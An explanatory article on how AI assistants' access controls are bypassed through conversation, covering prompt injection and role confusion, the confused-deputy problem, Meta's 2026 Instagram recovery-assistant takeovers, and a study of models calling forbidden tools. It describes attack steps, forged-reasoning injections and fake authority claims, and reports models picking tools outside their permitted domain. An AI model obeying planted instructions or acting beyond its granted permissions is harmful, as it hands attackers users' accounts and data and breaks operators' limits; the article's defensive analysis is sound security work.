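# How conversation gets past access controls on AI assistants

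## What an access control is, and what a conversation can change

An access control is a rule about who may see or do what, together with the mechanism that enforces it. For example, a bank's website shows customers only their own balances. Most access controls involve two steps. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides whether that person may have what they ask for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because they fail differently. A system can correctly identify who is asking and still hand over something that person has no right to.

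In recent years companies have put AI assistants inside apps that already had access controls, such as logins, roles and filters. Such an assistant is a large language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment) connected to the company's systems. Customers type ordinary sentences, and the assistant looks up their orders, resets their passwords or sends emails for them. The access controls stay in place, but in 2025 and 2026 people got past some of them by talking to the model or leaving text where it would read it, often without breaking any code. Whether this worked depended largely on which part of the app decided what was permitted.

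### The path of one request

Suppose a customer logs in to an online shop's app and types "show me my last order" in the chat. At login, code compares the password with a stored record and opens a session, a temporary entry on the server that links messages from this phone to customer 4117. No model takes part in either step, so nothing the customer types in the chat can change the result.

The app then sends the message to the model, preceded by the system prompt, the developer's text telling the model how to behave. The system prompt may give the shop's name and a tone of voice, and it often contains rules such as "discuss only the customer's own orders". Only the model's tendency to follow instructions enforces such a rule, even though the rule reads like an access control.

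The model also receives a list of tools, which are functions it can call, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. Code fixes the list, so if it has no refund tool, no conversation can add one. To look up an order, the model picks that tool and fills in the values. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model emits a structured request, and the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry it out. Ordinary code can therefore refuse the request before it runs. Surapani and colleagues centre their review on this chance to refuse. In their view, the authorisation check should examine the model's output and never treat it as the decision.

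The developer can write an order tool that takes a customer number from the model, or one that takes no number and has the code fetch it from the session. An honest customer gets the same answer either way. With the first design, a customer who convinces the model that they are asking on behalf of their mother, customer 5230, may get the model to call the tool with her number. With the second, persuading the model can't change whose orders the tool looks up, because the number never passes through the conversation. The second design is an example of a deterministic control, which is a check or constraint in ordinary code whose result does not depend on the model's judgement.

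Common toolkits leave that control for the developer to add. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let the developer choose which tools to expose, but by default none checked the values in a call against a policy before running it. In a demonstration with a mock merchant, LangChain's default code ran a call that moved the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, because the tool existed and the account number had the right format. A short program that compared the account with a list outside the model's reach blocked the same call. The audit covers only defaults, and Stripe's servers may apply checks that its public code does not show.

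The tool passes the request to the back end, the servers and databases where the app does its work. The back end usually checks permissions too, but it checks those of the account the request arrives under. That may be a service account, which belongs to the software and may be able to read every customer's orders. Or the assistant may have delegated permission, which lets it do only what customer 4117 may do. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), warns against serving individual users through one generic, highly privileged account. It recommends that downstream systems check whether the specific user is allowed to make each request.

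Last, the order record goes back to the model, which turns it into a sentence. Information can leak here even when every earlier step worked. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical shop whose back end sends the assistant more than the app's screens display, including session identifiers and internal customer numbers. The screens hide those fields by not displaying them, but the model may include them in its reply when a customer asks for the "technical details" of an order.

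| Point on the path | Question of permission | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Who is this? | Code |
| Session | Which customer sent this message? | Code |
| System prompt | Does the request fit the written rules? | The model |
| Choice of tool and values | What should happen, and to whose data? | The model, within a list that code fixes |
| Tool call | May this call run with these values? | Code, if the developer wrote a check; otherwise the model's choice stands |
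| Back end | May this account read or change this record? | Code, according to the rights of the account |
| Reply | Which details does the customer get to see? | The model, unless code has already removed some |

### A software flaw and its cure

A deterministic control can have a software flaw, meaning code that does something its author did not intend, but someone can find the flaw and correct the code. Mellafe Zuvic found one in an early version of the checking program just described. The program compared each payment with a ceiling, but let through the value that computers use for "not a number", which is neither above a ceiling nor below it. A better comparison fixed the flaw.

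The best-known flaw of this type is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. Suppose the shop's order search builds each query by inserting whatever the customer types into the text of a command that finds orders by customer name. An attacker can type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, followed by more SQL, which the database runs as part of the command. If the added SQL contains a condition that is always true, the search can return everyone's orders.

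Parameterised queries prevent this attack. As OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains, the developer first writes the complete command with a placeholder for the name, then passes the name separately. The command is already set when the database receives the name. If an attacker enters the same SQL, the database looks for a customer whose name is literally that string, including the quotation mark. This works whatever the attacker types, so nobody has to keep a list of suspicious inputs.

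Parameterised queries cannot take table or column names as parameters, so developers have to match those names against a fixed list. They also do not check authorisation. An attacker can replace one legitimate value with another, such as somebody else's order number, and a correctly written query will return that order if the application's database account has permission to read it. For that reason, OWASP also advises developers to give each account only the rights it needs.

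### Why a model has no placeholder

A language model receives text as tokens, fragments of words that it handles as numbers. The system prompt, the customer's message and the results from tools all reach it in one sequence. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, notes in its documentation that a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens". Special control tokens mark where each participant's turn begins, and they are a model's closest equivalent to a placeholder. But a database engine is built to treat parameters differently from commands, while a model has only learned from examples that text after one marker usually deserves more obedience than text after another.

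Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the markers affect a model's processing. They wrapped each of a set of web passages, unchanged, in the markers for five roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its reply, and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Since the passages were identical across roles, the classifier could learn only the markers' effect. Next they put user messages from 200 real conversations inside the markers for tool output. If the markers had governed the model's processing, the classifier would have rated these messages as tool output. Across four models, it gave "user" an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent and "tool output" never more than 20 per cent, which shows that what the text sounded like had more effect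 than its label.

The same measure predicted what assistants did. In 1,000 trials, an assistant had to summarise a web page that contained a planted command to send out a private file. The assistant obeyed 2 per cent of the time when the command registered least as user text, and 70 per cent of the time when it registered most. Ye and colleagues tested only four models, all of moderate size, and leave larger ones to future work.

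Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's wishes in this way. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides it in material the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a delivery note. For example, a job applicant might use invisible text in a CV to tell the recruiter's model to approve them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for text from a third party, which excludes the direct kind.

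The two kinds of injection involve different people's access rights. A customer who types an injection into the shop's chat is already logged in and wants more access than their account allows. Someone who plants text in a delivery note may have no account at all. They need another person's assistant to read the note, and then they act with that person's rights.

Singh and colleagues class prompt injection with SQL injection because in both a system treats data as an instruction. A technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who signs as David C, thinks the comparison is harmful. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, he accepts the resemblance but fears it will lead developers to expect a similar fix. A model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Inside it, he writes, "there is only ever 'next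 token'". Developers can try to add the distinction by training the model to favour instructions over data, marking the data more clearly, or scanning for attacks.

Such measures have an effect. When Ye and colleagues planted a standard fake user command in a web page, most of the models they tested obeyed it 0 to 2 per cent of the time. When they added text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70 per cent. They conclude that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but not who was speaking. Some designers no longer rely on the model to make this distinction. CaMeL, for instance, enforces permissions outside the model.

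### The confused deputy

The idea that best describes what goes wrong comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper tells what Hardy called a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the compiler, so it gave the compiler permission to write in the system directory that held the statistics file. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the place for debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging text overwrote the bills.

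Hardy then tries to find the faulty line and cannot. If the compiler refused to write to any file in that directory, it would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. If it refused the billing file by name, it would need a new exception for each sensitive file added later. The code that wrote the output was correct until somebody gave the compiler an extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and could not specify which it was using for which file. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, a name still used for a program that has more rights than the person it serves and is led by that person to use those rights on their behalf.

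Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which authority to act under. Before long, some programs needed more than two hats. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. If customers must supply a capability for their debugging output, a customer with no right to the billing file cannot supply one for that file.

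An assistant with a service account stands where the compiler stood. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) puts the condition in symbols. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, each made up of a party and a resource it may access. The assistant acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target for which

(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

In the example, an employee who has no right to the personnel database asks to see all salaries, and the assistant, which does have that right, answers. Delegated permission prevents this failure because the assistant then has no rights beyond the employee's. It does not help when a manager who is allowed to see the salaries asks the assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction to send them elsewhere. The manager's pair is in R throughout, and the person without the right is the author of the email. Surapani and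 colleagues also count this as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the assistant acts on outside content with the user's authority.

Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, as Tymshare did, but David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Some text will always be able to mislead it, he says, so developers can make this less likely and limit the damage but cannot remove the risk. He tells them to plan as if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call, and to rely on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between two developers: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice.

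The argument is about the model and doesn't extend to every system that contains one. If the order tool takes its customer number from the session, even a misled model cannot use it to fetch customer 5230's order. David C writes that prompt injection "may never" have a complete remedy. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI took a similar position that month, calling the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

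Recorded incidents are fewer than such statements suggest. In August 2026 OWASP published a new edition of its list of risks for language-model applications, and practitioners again ranked prompt injection first. It would have missed the top ten if ranked only by the number of recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard against it, so fewer clean attacks reach the public databases. That is plausible, but the count could also be low because attackers have found easier methods.

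### How far the comparison with staff goes

Businesses have always depended on employees whom a stranger might persuade to do something they shouldn't. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, asks why a drive-through worker refuses when a driver orders a cheeseburger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. People have a general instinct for what is normal and what is risky. They pick up social norms and remember who has cheated them. Their employer adds procedures, approvals and a manager to consult. People also have what the essay calls an "interruption reflex", which makes them stop and think again when something feels wrong. According to the essay, a model reduces all these layers to similarity between texts, and its training to be helpful and to give an answer makes it less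 likely to consult a manager.

The essay acknowledges that people are easy to fool. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man telephoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer, and talked managers into strip-searching their employees. Firms expect some deception and limit the damage it can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends the same approach for assistants. A support worker who can give refunds will eventually believe a false story, so a separate system caps the amount. OpenAI reports that the most effective attacks now resemble this kind of deception more than a blunt command. In a 2025 example that worked in half of the tests, an email written like a routine follow-up to a meeting told the assistant that it had full authorisation to process employee profiles.

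The comparison is therefore a sound guide to designing limits, but a much weaker account of what happens inside the model. The Decoder, a news site, called OpenAI's use of it misleading. A shop worker hears from the manager and from customers through different channels and can see who is speaking, whereas a model receives both kinds of message in one sequence. A worker who has turned down the same stranger nine times will also be on guard at the tenth attempt, but an attacker refused by a model can often start again in a new chat.

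Experiments also suggest that "persuasion" is a loose word for some of these attacks, because they succeed mainly by imitating the model's own reasoning, and it hardly matters whether the argument is believable. Ye and colleagues gave models harmful requests together with forged reasoning that argued for compliance. Plausible arguments succeeded 63 per cent of the time, and absurd ones, such as an argument based on the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers kept the argument but rewrote it so that it no longer sounded like the model's own reasoning, success fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

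OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human agent would, but says using one will not always be feasible or cost-effective. Schneier and Raghavan say nobody yet knows whether a model that takes trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel can ever be immune.

### Two questions for each case

Reports of these attacks tend to call all of them prompt injection, or all of them hacking. Two questions separate them better.

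One way to locate the fault is to consider whether the attack would still work if a plain web form replaced the model and sent the same fields to the same back end under the same account. If it would, the missing or broken control lies behind the model, and a better-behaved model would only hide the gap. An order tool that accepts any customer number under a service account fails this test, because anyone could enter customer number 5230 into the form. It fails even if the system prompt told the model to refuse, because that rule was only an obstacle for the attacker to talk past, and the form would not include it.

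An attack depends on a software flaw if it would fail when all the code does what its programmers intended. Correcting the flaw will stop that particular attack. If the attack would still work, no such correction exists, and the developers have to change who holds which rights or what they trust the model to decide. Permission settings do not count as code here. Tymshare's compiler and operating system both did what their programmers intended, and the harm came from a permission that the company had granted on purpose.

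The answers can combine in any way.

| Works with a web form? | Works with correct code? | Where the fault lies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A software flaw that the model merely gives access to | SQL injection in the order search |
| Yes | Yes | Rights that are too broad, with no check on the person asking | Hardy's compiler; an order tool that accepts any customer number |
| No | Yes | Trust in the model's reading of a text | A hidden line in a delivery note makes the assistant email the customer's address to a stranger |
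| No | No | A misled model and a software flaw together | The same hidden line, where a faulty filter lets through an email it should have blocked |

The second question is harder to answer from outside. Few companies publish their back-end code, so in a case like the Instagram account takeovers of 2026, an outsider has to work from the company's explanation and what the attackers managed to do.

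## Instagram's account recovery assistant, 2026

People who are locked out of an account can't prove who they are by logging in, so the service has to judge from other evidence whether the person asking is the owner. In 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, put a language model at the start of this process. Between about 17 April and 31 May, attackers used it to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts.

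### What Meta let the assistant do

Meta previewed its AI support assistant in December 2025 and launched it widely in March 2026. Meta (2026) announced that the assistant would be able to reset passwords, change profile settings and take other actions for users, first on Facebook and later on Instagram. Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in to either service, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

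Users had good reason to want faster help. Krebs on Security (2026), Brian Krebs's news site, quoted a security blog's claim that recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. Meta credits its automated agents with a 30 per cent rise over the previous year in the number of American and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts, according to Isaac and Tan's New York Times story *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026).

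Meta called the recovery tool High Touch Support. Someone locked out of Instagram could open a chat and ask the tool to send a password reset link to their email address. A password reset is one of the most sensitive actions in the app because whoever completes it can usually log in, read the private messages and change the username.

Unlike the online shop's customer, a locked-out user isn't logged in, so code can't get their identity from a session. The safest design would take only the username from the conversation and have code look up the email address in Instagram's records. Meta's tool accepted an address from the user, so the account's safety depended on checking that address against the one on file.

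### Six weeks of takeovers

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May. Hackers may have known of the weakness since March, according to a 404 Media report cited in MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026). Isaac and Tan's text puts the hackers' discovery in May, which does not fit a breach in April, but GigaLaw's summary of their story, *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts*, gives March.

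On 31 May, instructions for taking over an account spread through several Telegram channels, together with a video by pro-Iranian hackers. The attacker in the video first made the connection appear to come from near the account owner's home, because Instagram treats a familiar location as evidence that the user is the owner. The attacker then started an ordinary password reset, opened the support chat and asked the assistant to use a new email address for the account. *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a description in which the assistant sent a verification code to the new address and the attacker typed it into the chat. A password reset button then appeared, and the attacker chose a new password.

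The code proved only that the attacker could read a mailbox they had named. This apparent security check did not connect that mailbox with the account's owner.

Some attackers wanted publicity and posted pro-Iranian messages from the account of John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Others wanted short usernames, such as common first names, which collectors buy on a grey market. The hackers behind the video claimed the names they took were worth more than half a million dollars. Reports also named as targets the beauty retailer Sephora, the home security company SimpliSafe and Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who once worked at Meta.

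The best-known example, the White House account from Barack Obama's presidency, is also the least certain. The account had been dormant since 2017 and began to post similar messages that weekend. Meta confirmed the hack but disputed that it involved this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The victims Isaac and Tan name from Meta's internal documents include SimpliSafe and the Space Force official but not the White House account.

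Meta shut down the recovery tool on 31 May, the day it discovered the attacks. It also cancelled every outstanding reset link the tool had produced and made the owners of affected accounts pass a security check before regaining access.

### A tricked chatbot or a missing check

Most early coverage focused on the model. The first report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, blamed the practice of handing technical support to AI. Krebs on Security wrote that attackers had tricked the bot. It quoted Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, who compared the bot to a support worker persuaded to give a caller access to someone else's account.

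Meta gave state attorneys general a different explanation. In its letter to Nebraska's attorney general, *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the fault was "a bug in a separate code path", which failed to verify that the address the requester supplied matched the one on the account. The system sent a reset link to an unfamiliar address when it should have rejected the address. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told The New York Times that back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

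The two accounts agree on most of what happened. The fault was in the back end, and the model's gullibility had little to do with it. Suppose Instagram had replaced the chat with a web form that asked for a username and an email address and passed both to the same back end. The back end would still have sent the link without checking the address against its records, and an attacker would have got into the account without having to persuade a model.

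The reported exchange supports this reading. It contained no forged reasoning or hidden instructions. The attacker falsely claimed to own the account, but anyone who enters another person's username in a "forgot password" form implicitly makes the same claim. The tool's whole purpose was to help people who said they were locked out. A more suspicious model could have refused some requests, but an owner and a thief can write the same sentence, so only checking Instagram's records would tell them apart.

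It is harder to tell whether the attack depended on a software flaw, because Meta has not published the code. If its programmers wrote a comparison that failed, or intended every route to a reset to include one but missed this route, then the attack exploited a software flaw, as SQL injection does, and the model only provided access to it. But Krebs on Security described adding an email address as part of the assistant's standard reset procedure. Some honest users lose access to their old mailbox, and a company might deliberately let them supply a new address after weaker checks, such as location. In that case the code worked as Meta intended, and the mistake was to let people add an address on such weak evidence of their identity.

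Meta's letter suggests that the fault was a bug rather than a design decision. The company wrote that the system "incorrectly" sent the links, and it promised to repair the check before relaunching the tool. Meta has an interest in calling a bad design a bug, though it would also take a risk by misinforming an attorney general. The location of the fault is well supported, but the claim that it was a bug rests mainly on Meta's word.

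Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) called the assistant a confused deputy. The term fits under either explanation, because the recovery system was allowed to change the account and the stranger was not. The usual remedy, having the assistant act only with permissions delegated by the user, was not available because someone who has not yet proved their identity has no permissions to delegate.

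Schneier accepts that Meta has probably blocked this tactic, but he expects many others, which "cannot be blocked as a class", and concludes that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job. That conclusion is too strong for the failure Meta describes. A deterministic control that sends reset links only to addresses already on the account, as a commenter under Schneier's post proposed, would prevent it. Schneier's argument is stronger for owners who have lost both their password and their old mailbox. The restriction shuts them out, and if a model decides whose story to accept, attackers can keep trying new ones.

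### What the assistant added

Thieves had stolen valuable Instagram usernames for years by sending the owner a convincing fake message, taking over the owner's phone number, or bribing someone at a telecoms company, according to TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026). The assistant gave them an easier method that required no technical skill and no contact with the victim. MacRumors reported that takeovers increased once the instructions were public.

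A badly built web form would have been just as easy to abuse. The assistant mattered because it was a new way to reach account recovery, and Meta had connected it to an action that could make people lose their accounts. OWASP calls this kind of mistake excessive agency, which means giving a model-based system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires.

The three parts of that definition apply differently here. The function itself is hard to call excessive, since a recovery tool that cannot start a password reset would be of little use. The permission was too broad, because the tool could have a reset link sent to an address with no previous connection to the account, while most locked-out users need only a link to their existing address. As for autonomy, TechCrunch reported that no Meta employee or contractor took part in the chats, so nobody could question a request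 before the link went out.

A human support agent might also have been deceived, although The Next Web claimed that one would have verified the caller's identity. Callers deceive human agents too, and an agent using the same back end would also have had no automatic comparison to rely on. But a human support desk would have limited the pace of the attacks. Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected, or about 450 a day over the period in its filing, although the attacks were probably concentrated towards the end. Even careless staff might have noticed many strangers with new email addresses asking for short, valuable usernames.

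Automated monitoring could in principle also detect such a pattern. In its March announcement, Meta described an AI system that had prevented a takeover by connecting three events: a login from a new location, a password change and profile edits. The Instagram attackers avoided the first sign by imitating the owner's location. Meta has not said whether that system monitored the recovery tool, or why the attacks went undiscovered for more than six weeks.

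### Why two-factor authentication held

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity after the password, usually a short code from an app or a text message. Early reports disagreed about whether it had stopped the attackers. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that they had bypassed it entirely, and MacRumors reported that they appeared to have done so in some cases. But Krebs on Security had reported that the attackers who released the video said their method failed against any account with two-factor authentication.

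A correction resolves most of the conflict over whether two-factor authentication protected accounts. On 10 June the technology site Engadget amended *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) to explain that attackers had triggered password resets on accounts with two-factor authentication but had not got into them. Meta said the same in its letter. After changing the password, an attacker could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Owners who had turned it on could easily have concluded that it had failed when they found their password changed.

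At least one claim remains unexplained. In Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, published on 3 June, Wong said that someone had taken over a secondary account of hers even though it had two-factor authentication. The attacker may have used another weakness or method, which Meta's general statement does not rule out. But this is a single case, and both the attackers' own admission and a formal notification by the company weigh against it.

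The second factor still protected accounts because it was independent of the check that failed. The recovery tool could change the password, but logging in still required something the owner had registered before the attack, which the attacker could not supply by naming a new mailbox. Several other checks on account access gave much less protection.

| Check | What passing it showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
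| Familiar location | The connection seemed to come from near the owner's home | Attackers imitated the location |
| Code sent to the new address | The requester could read a mailbox of their own choice | Attackers passed it without cheating |
| Match with the address on file | The requester had named the owner's mailbox | The check failed, according to Meta |
| Selfie, in some cases | The face looked like the owner's | Attackers reportedly used AI-generated video |
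| Second factor at login | The requester had something the owner had registered earlier | It stopped the takeover |

Adding checks helps only if the attacker can't get past all of them with the same method or with almost no effort. Malwarebytes reported that attackers made selfie videos from pictures the account owners had posted on Instagram. But Krebs on Security judged that even a code sent by text message, the weakest second factor Instagram offers, would probably have been enough to stop them.

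The second factor would have given no protection if the recovery assistant had also been able to switch it off. Companies have a reason to give a support tool that ability, because people lose phones as well as passwords. If they do, one mistaken decision can defeat both the password and the second factor. The second factor also protected only owners who had turned it on in advance, and thousands of people had not.

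### How many accounts

The Maine listing gives 20,225 as the total number of people affected, including 30 in Maine. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta counted 37 residents who had no two-factor authentication, whose passwords were reset through the tool, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta called this an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the real owners. If it counted the total in the same way, 20,225 is also an upper bound on the number of takeovers.

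ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) counts all 20,225 victims as Americans, but the Maine form does not limit the total to the United States. The state figures suggest that the total includes people in other countries. Nebraska has about 0.6 per cent of the US population, so if all the victims were American and evenly spread, Nebraska would have about 120 and Maine about 80. Both states reported fewer than half as many. This is only a rough test, because the attackers chose accounts for their names.

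A few days later, Isaac and Tan reported a larger figure from Meta's internal documents, which showed that the attacks had affected roughly 34,000 accounts. Of these, attackers had breached about 20,000, which is close to the official total, and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. Android Authority's headline, *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), overstates what the documents show by describing all the affected accounts as exposed.

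No published source explains the other 14,000 or so. Attackers most likely reset the passwords of these accounts but were then blocked by two-factor authentication, since Meta left such accounts out of its official count and Engadget confirmed in a correction that they existed. Some owners may also have stopped an attack in other ways. If this is right, the faulty reset worked on roughly 34,000 accounts, and attackers used it to get into at most 20,225 of them.

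Meta wrote that it did not know what personal information, if any, intruders had accessed. An intruder could have read direct messages, contact details and dates of birth, and reached linked services.

### After the shutdown

Stone announced on Monday 1 June that Meta had resolved the issue. On Tuesday more users said they had lost accounts, and TechCrunch saw members of a Telegram channel advertising stolen names for sale and claiming that the method still worked. Android Authority reported an allegation from another channel that Meta had only removed the button that opened the support chat, and that attackers could still reach the service behind it with their own scripts.

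These reports don't establish that the technique still worked. TechCrunch warned that it was hard to know whether all the accounts had been stolen that way. People selling stolen names had a motive to exaggerate what they could still do, and owners may not have noticed a Saturday theft until Tuesday. Meta was also sending its own password reset emails, which a worried user could mistake for a new attack. Koebler (2026), in *Meta AI product marketed as "boosting support and safety"*, wrote that by 1 June other hackers had said on several Telegram channels that the method no longer worked.

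In a letter dated 5 June, Meta contradicted the allegation about the button, saying it had removed the vulnerable code from the live system. The original method probably stopped working, but no independent test of the repair has appeared, and some later thefts remain unexplained. Malwarebytes also passed on a report of a different attack, in which a modified version of the app sent the assistant hidden characters. If the report is accurate, that attack was prompt injection, unlike the main one.

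Meta paused only one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat", and left all its other AI support products running, according to the internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw. It promised the attorneys general to review similar recovery procedures across its apps, and it planned to notify affected users on 19 June. ClaimDepot lists California and Vermont among the other states that received a notice.

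By early December 2026, Meta did not appear to have announced a relaunch of the recovery tool or published the results of its review, and no lawsuit over the incident had become widely known. Meta continued to expand AI support elsewhere. In August, an assistant became the main source of help for outside programmers who build on Meta's platforms, as Lieberman announced in *Meta AI Developer Assistant Now Available for Developer Support* (2026). It answers questions on topics including account setup and configuring permissions.

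## Permissions written into the prompt, tested with forbidden tools

Meta's recovery tool failed because the back end did not make a comparison that ordinary code could have made. Many developers never write such a check, and instead state the permissions in the system prompt and leave the model to apply them. For example, they might tell an assistant that it serves the analytics team and may use only the analytics tools.

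### Why developers do it, and what the rule lacks

A developer can write such a rule in plain English in a minute and change it without touching the back end. Common toolkits also offer few alternatives. Many assistants find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a server to list its tools for an assistant and run the assistant's calls to them. As Uppala (2026) notes in *Prompts Don't Protect*, MCP has no built-in way to limit which tools an assistant can find or call based on its role.

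A rule in the prompt is only a request to the model. The forbidden tools stay on the model's list of tools, and the server will run any call to them because it has no copy of the rule.

Some systems give the model even less information about users and their permissions. For *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) read the code of four programs in the OpenClaw family, open-source software that connects language models to chat channels and tools. None of the four gave the model a stable identifier for the person writing or a list of what that person may do. Apart from some tools reserved for the owner, the model had to make almost every permission decision without reliable information about who was asking. OpenClaw's developers chose this design, since their security policy assumes a single trusted operator.

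OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* tells developers not to use the system prompt as a security control. One of its examples is a bank chatbot whose prompt sets a daily transaction limit of $5,000. A customer might get the model to reveal the limit, but OWASP considers it a bigger problem that the app relies on the model to apply its rules. OWASP wants authorisation checks to run outside the model, where they can be deterministic and auditable. If tasks need different levels of access, it recommends separate agents, each with only the rights its task requires. According to the security company Invicti, the 2026 edition of the list renames this entry "Hidden Context Exposure" and extends it to any hidden operational text.

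### Two hundred requests for a forbidden tool

Uppala measured how well models follow a written rule. He built a registry of 507 tools modelled on real services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and tagged each with a domain such as payments, analytics or identity. He then wrote 200 tasks that each required a tool from outside the assistant's own domain, such as a refund request sent to an analytics assistant. For each task, the model had to pick one tool from a list of 71 to 182 that included both domains.

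The tasks were of four kinds, with 50 of each:

- direct requests, which named the forbidden operation
- indirect requests, which implied it
- claims of authority, in which the writer professed to have the rank or approval to override the rules
- two-step requests, which began with a permitted job and then added a forbidden one.

Every model ran all 200 tasks under three conditions. The first had no rule. In the second, the system prompt listed each permitted tool by name, forbade all others "regardless of how the task is framed", and called any breach a security violation. In the third, a proxy (a program placed between the model and the tools) removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

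| Model | No rule | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |

Models chose forbidden tools in 48 to 68 per cent of scenarios when the prompt contained no rule against using them. These rates are only a baseline, because a model that picks the refund tool for a refund request is behaving correctly if nobody has told it not to. The paper's abstract confuses the two conditions by reporting that models chose forbidden tools at these rates "even when explicitly instructed not to".

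Listing the permitted tools helped a great deal with Llama and Haiku but only a little with Qwen. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Qwen's rate of rule-breaking runs from 30.5 to 43.9 per cent, too far above the other two models' results to be explained by chance. Uppala concludes that compliance has no reliable relationship to general capability. Three models are too few to establish that, but the results show that a developer can't assume a stronger model will comply better, since Haiku, the only one Uppala classes as a frontier model, broke the rule more often than Llama did. Even Llama's 4 per cent is a poor result for an access control, because an attacker who fails can reword the request and try again.

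### Claims of authority

Someone who claims a rank in the chat is trying to skip authentication, since no code has checked who they are. In one of Uppala's tasks, a self-described chief financial officer told an analytics assistant to override the access controls and make an urgent refund of $5,000. Haiku picked the refund tool. Without a rule it chose a forbidden tool in 96 per cent of the tasks of this kind, the highest rate in the experiment. With the permitted tools listed in the prompt, every rate fell except Qwen's for indirect requests, which rose from 52 to 58 per cent:

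| Kind of request, with the list in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6% | 12% | 34% |
| Indirect | 6% | 12% | 58% |
| Claim of authority | 4% | 22% | 34% |
| Two-step | 0% | 0% | 22% |

Uppala calls claims of authority the most dangerous kind of attack. When the prompt contained a rule, they were the most dangerous only for Haiku, and even there the evidence is thin, because 22 and 12 per cent are only 11 and 6 tasks out of 50. Qwen had the most trouble with indirect requests, perhaps because it did not connect them with the rule.

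Uppala blames training that rewards models for completing tasks and following authority figures, but the experiment does not test that explanation. The rule limited the assistant no matter who was writing to it, so the models did not need to judge whether the claims were true. Even the real chief financial officer should not have been able to get a refund from the analytics assistant.

### The proxy's two checks

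In Uppala's proxy, each assistant has a signed token that contains its role. When the assistant requests the list of tools, the proxy verifies the signature, looks up the role in a policy file and returns only the tools whose tags match. For example, the list returned to an analytics assistant does not include the refund tool.

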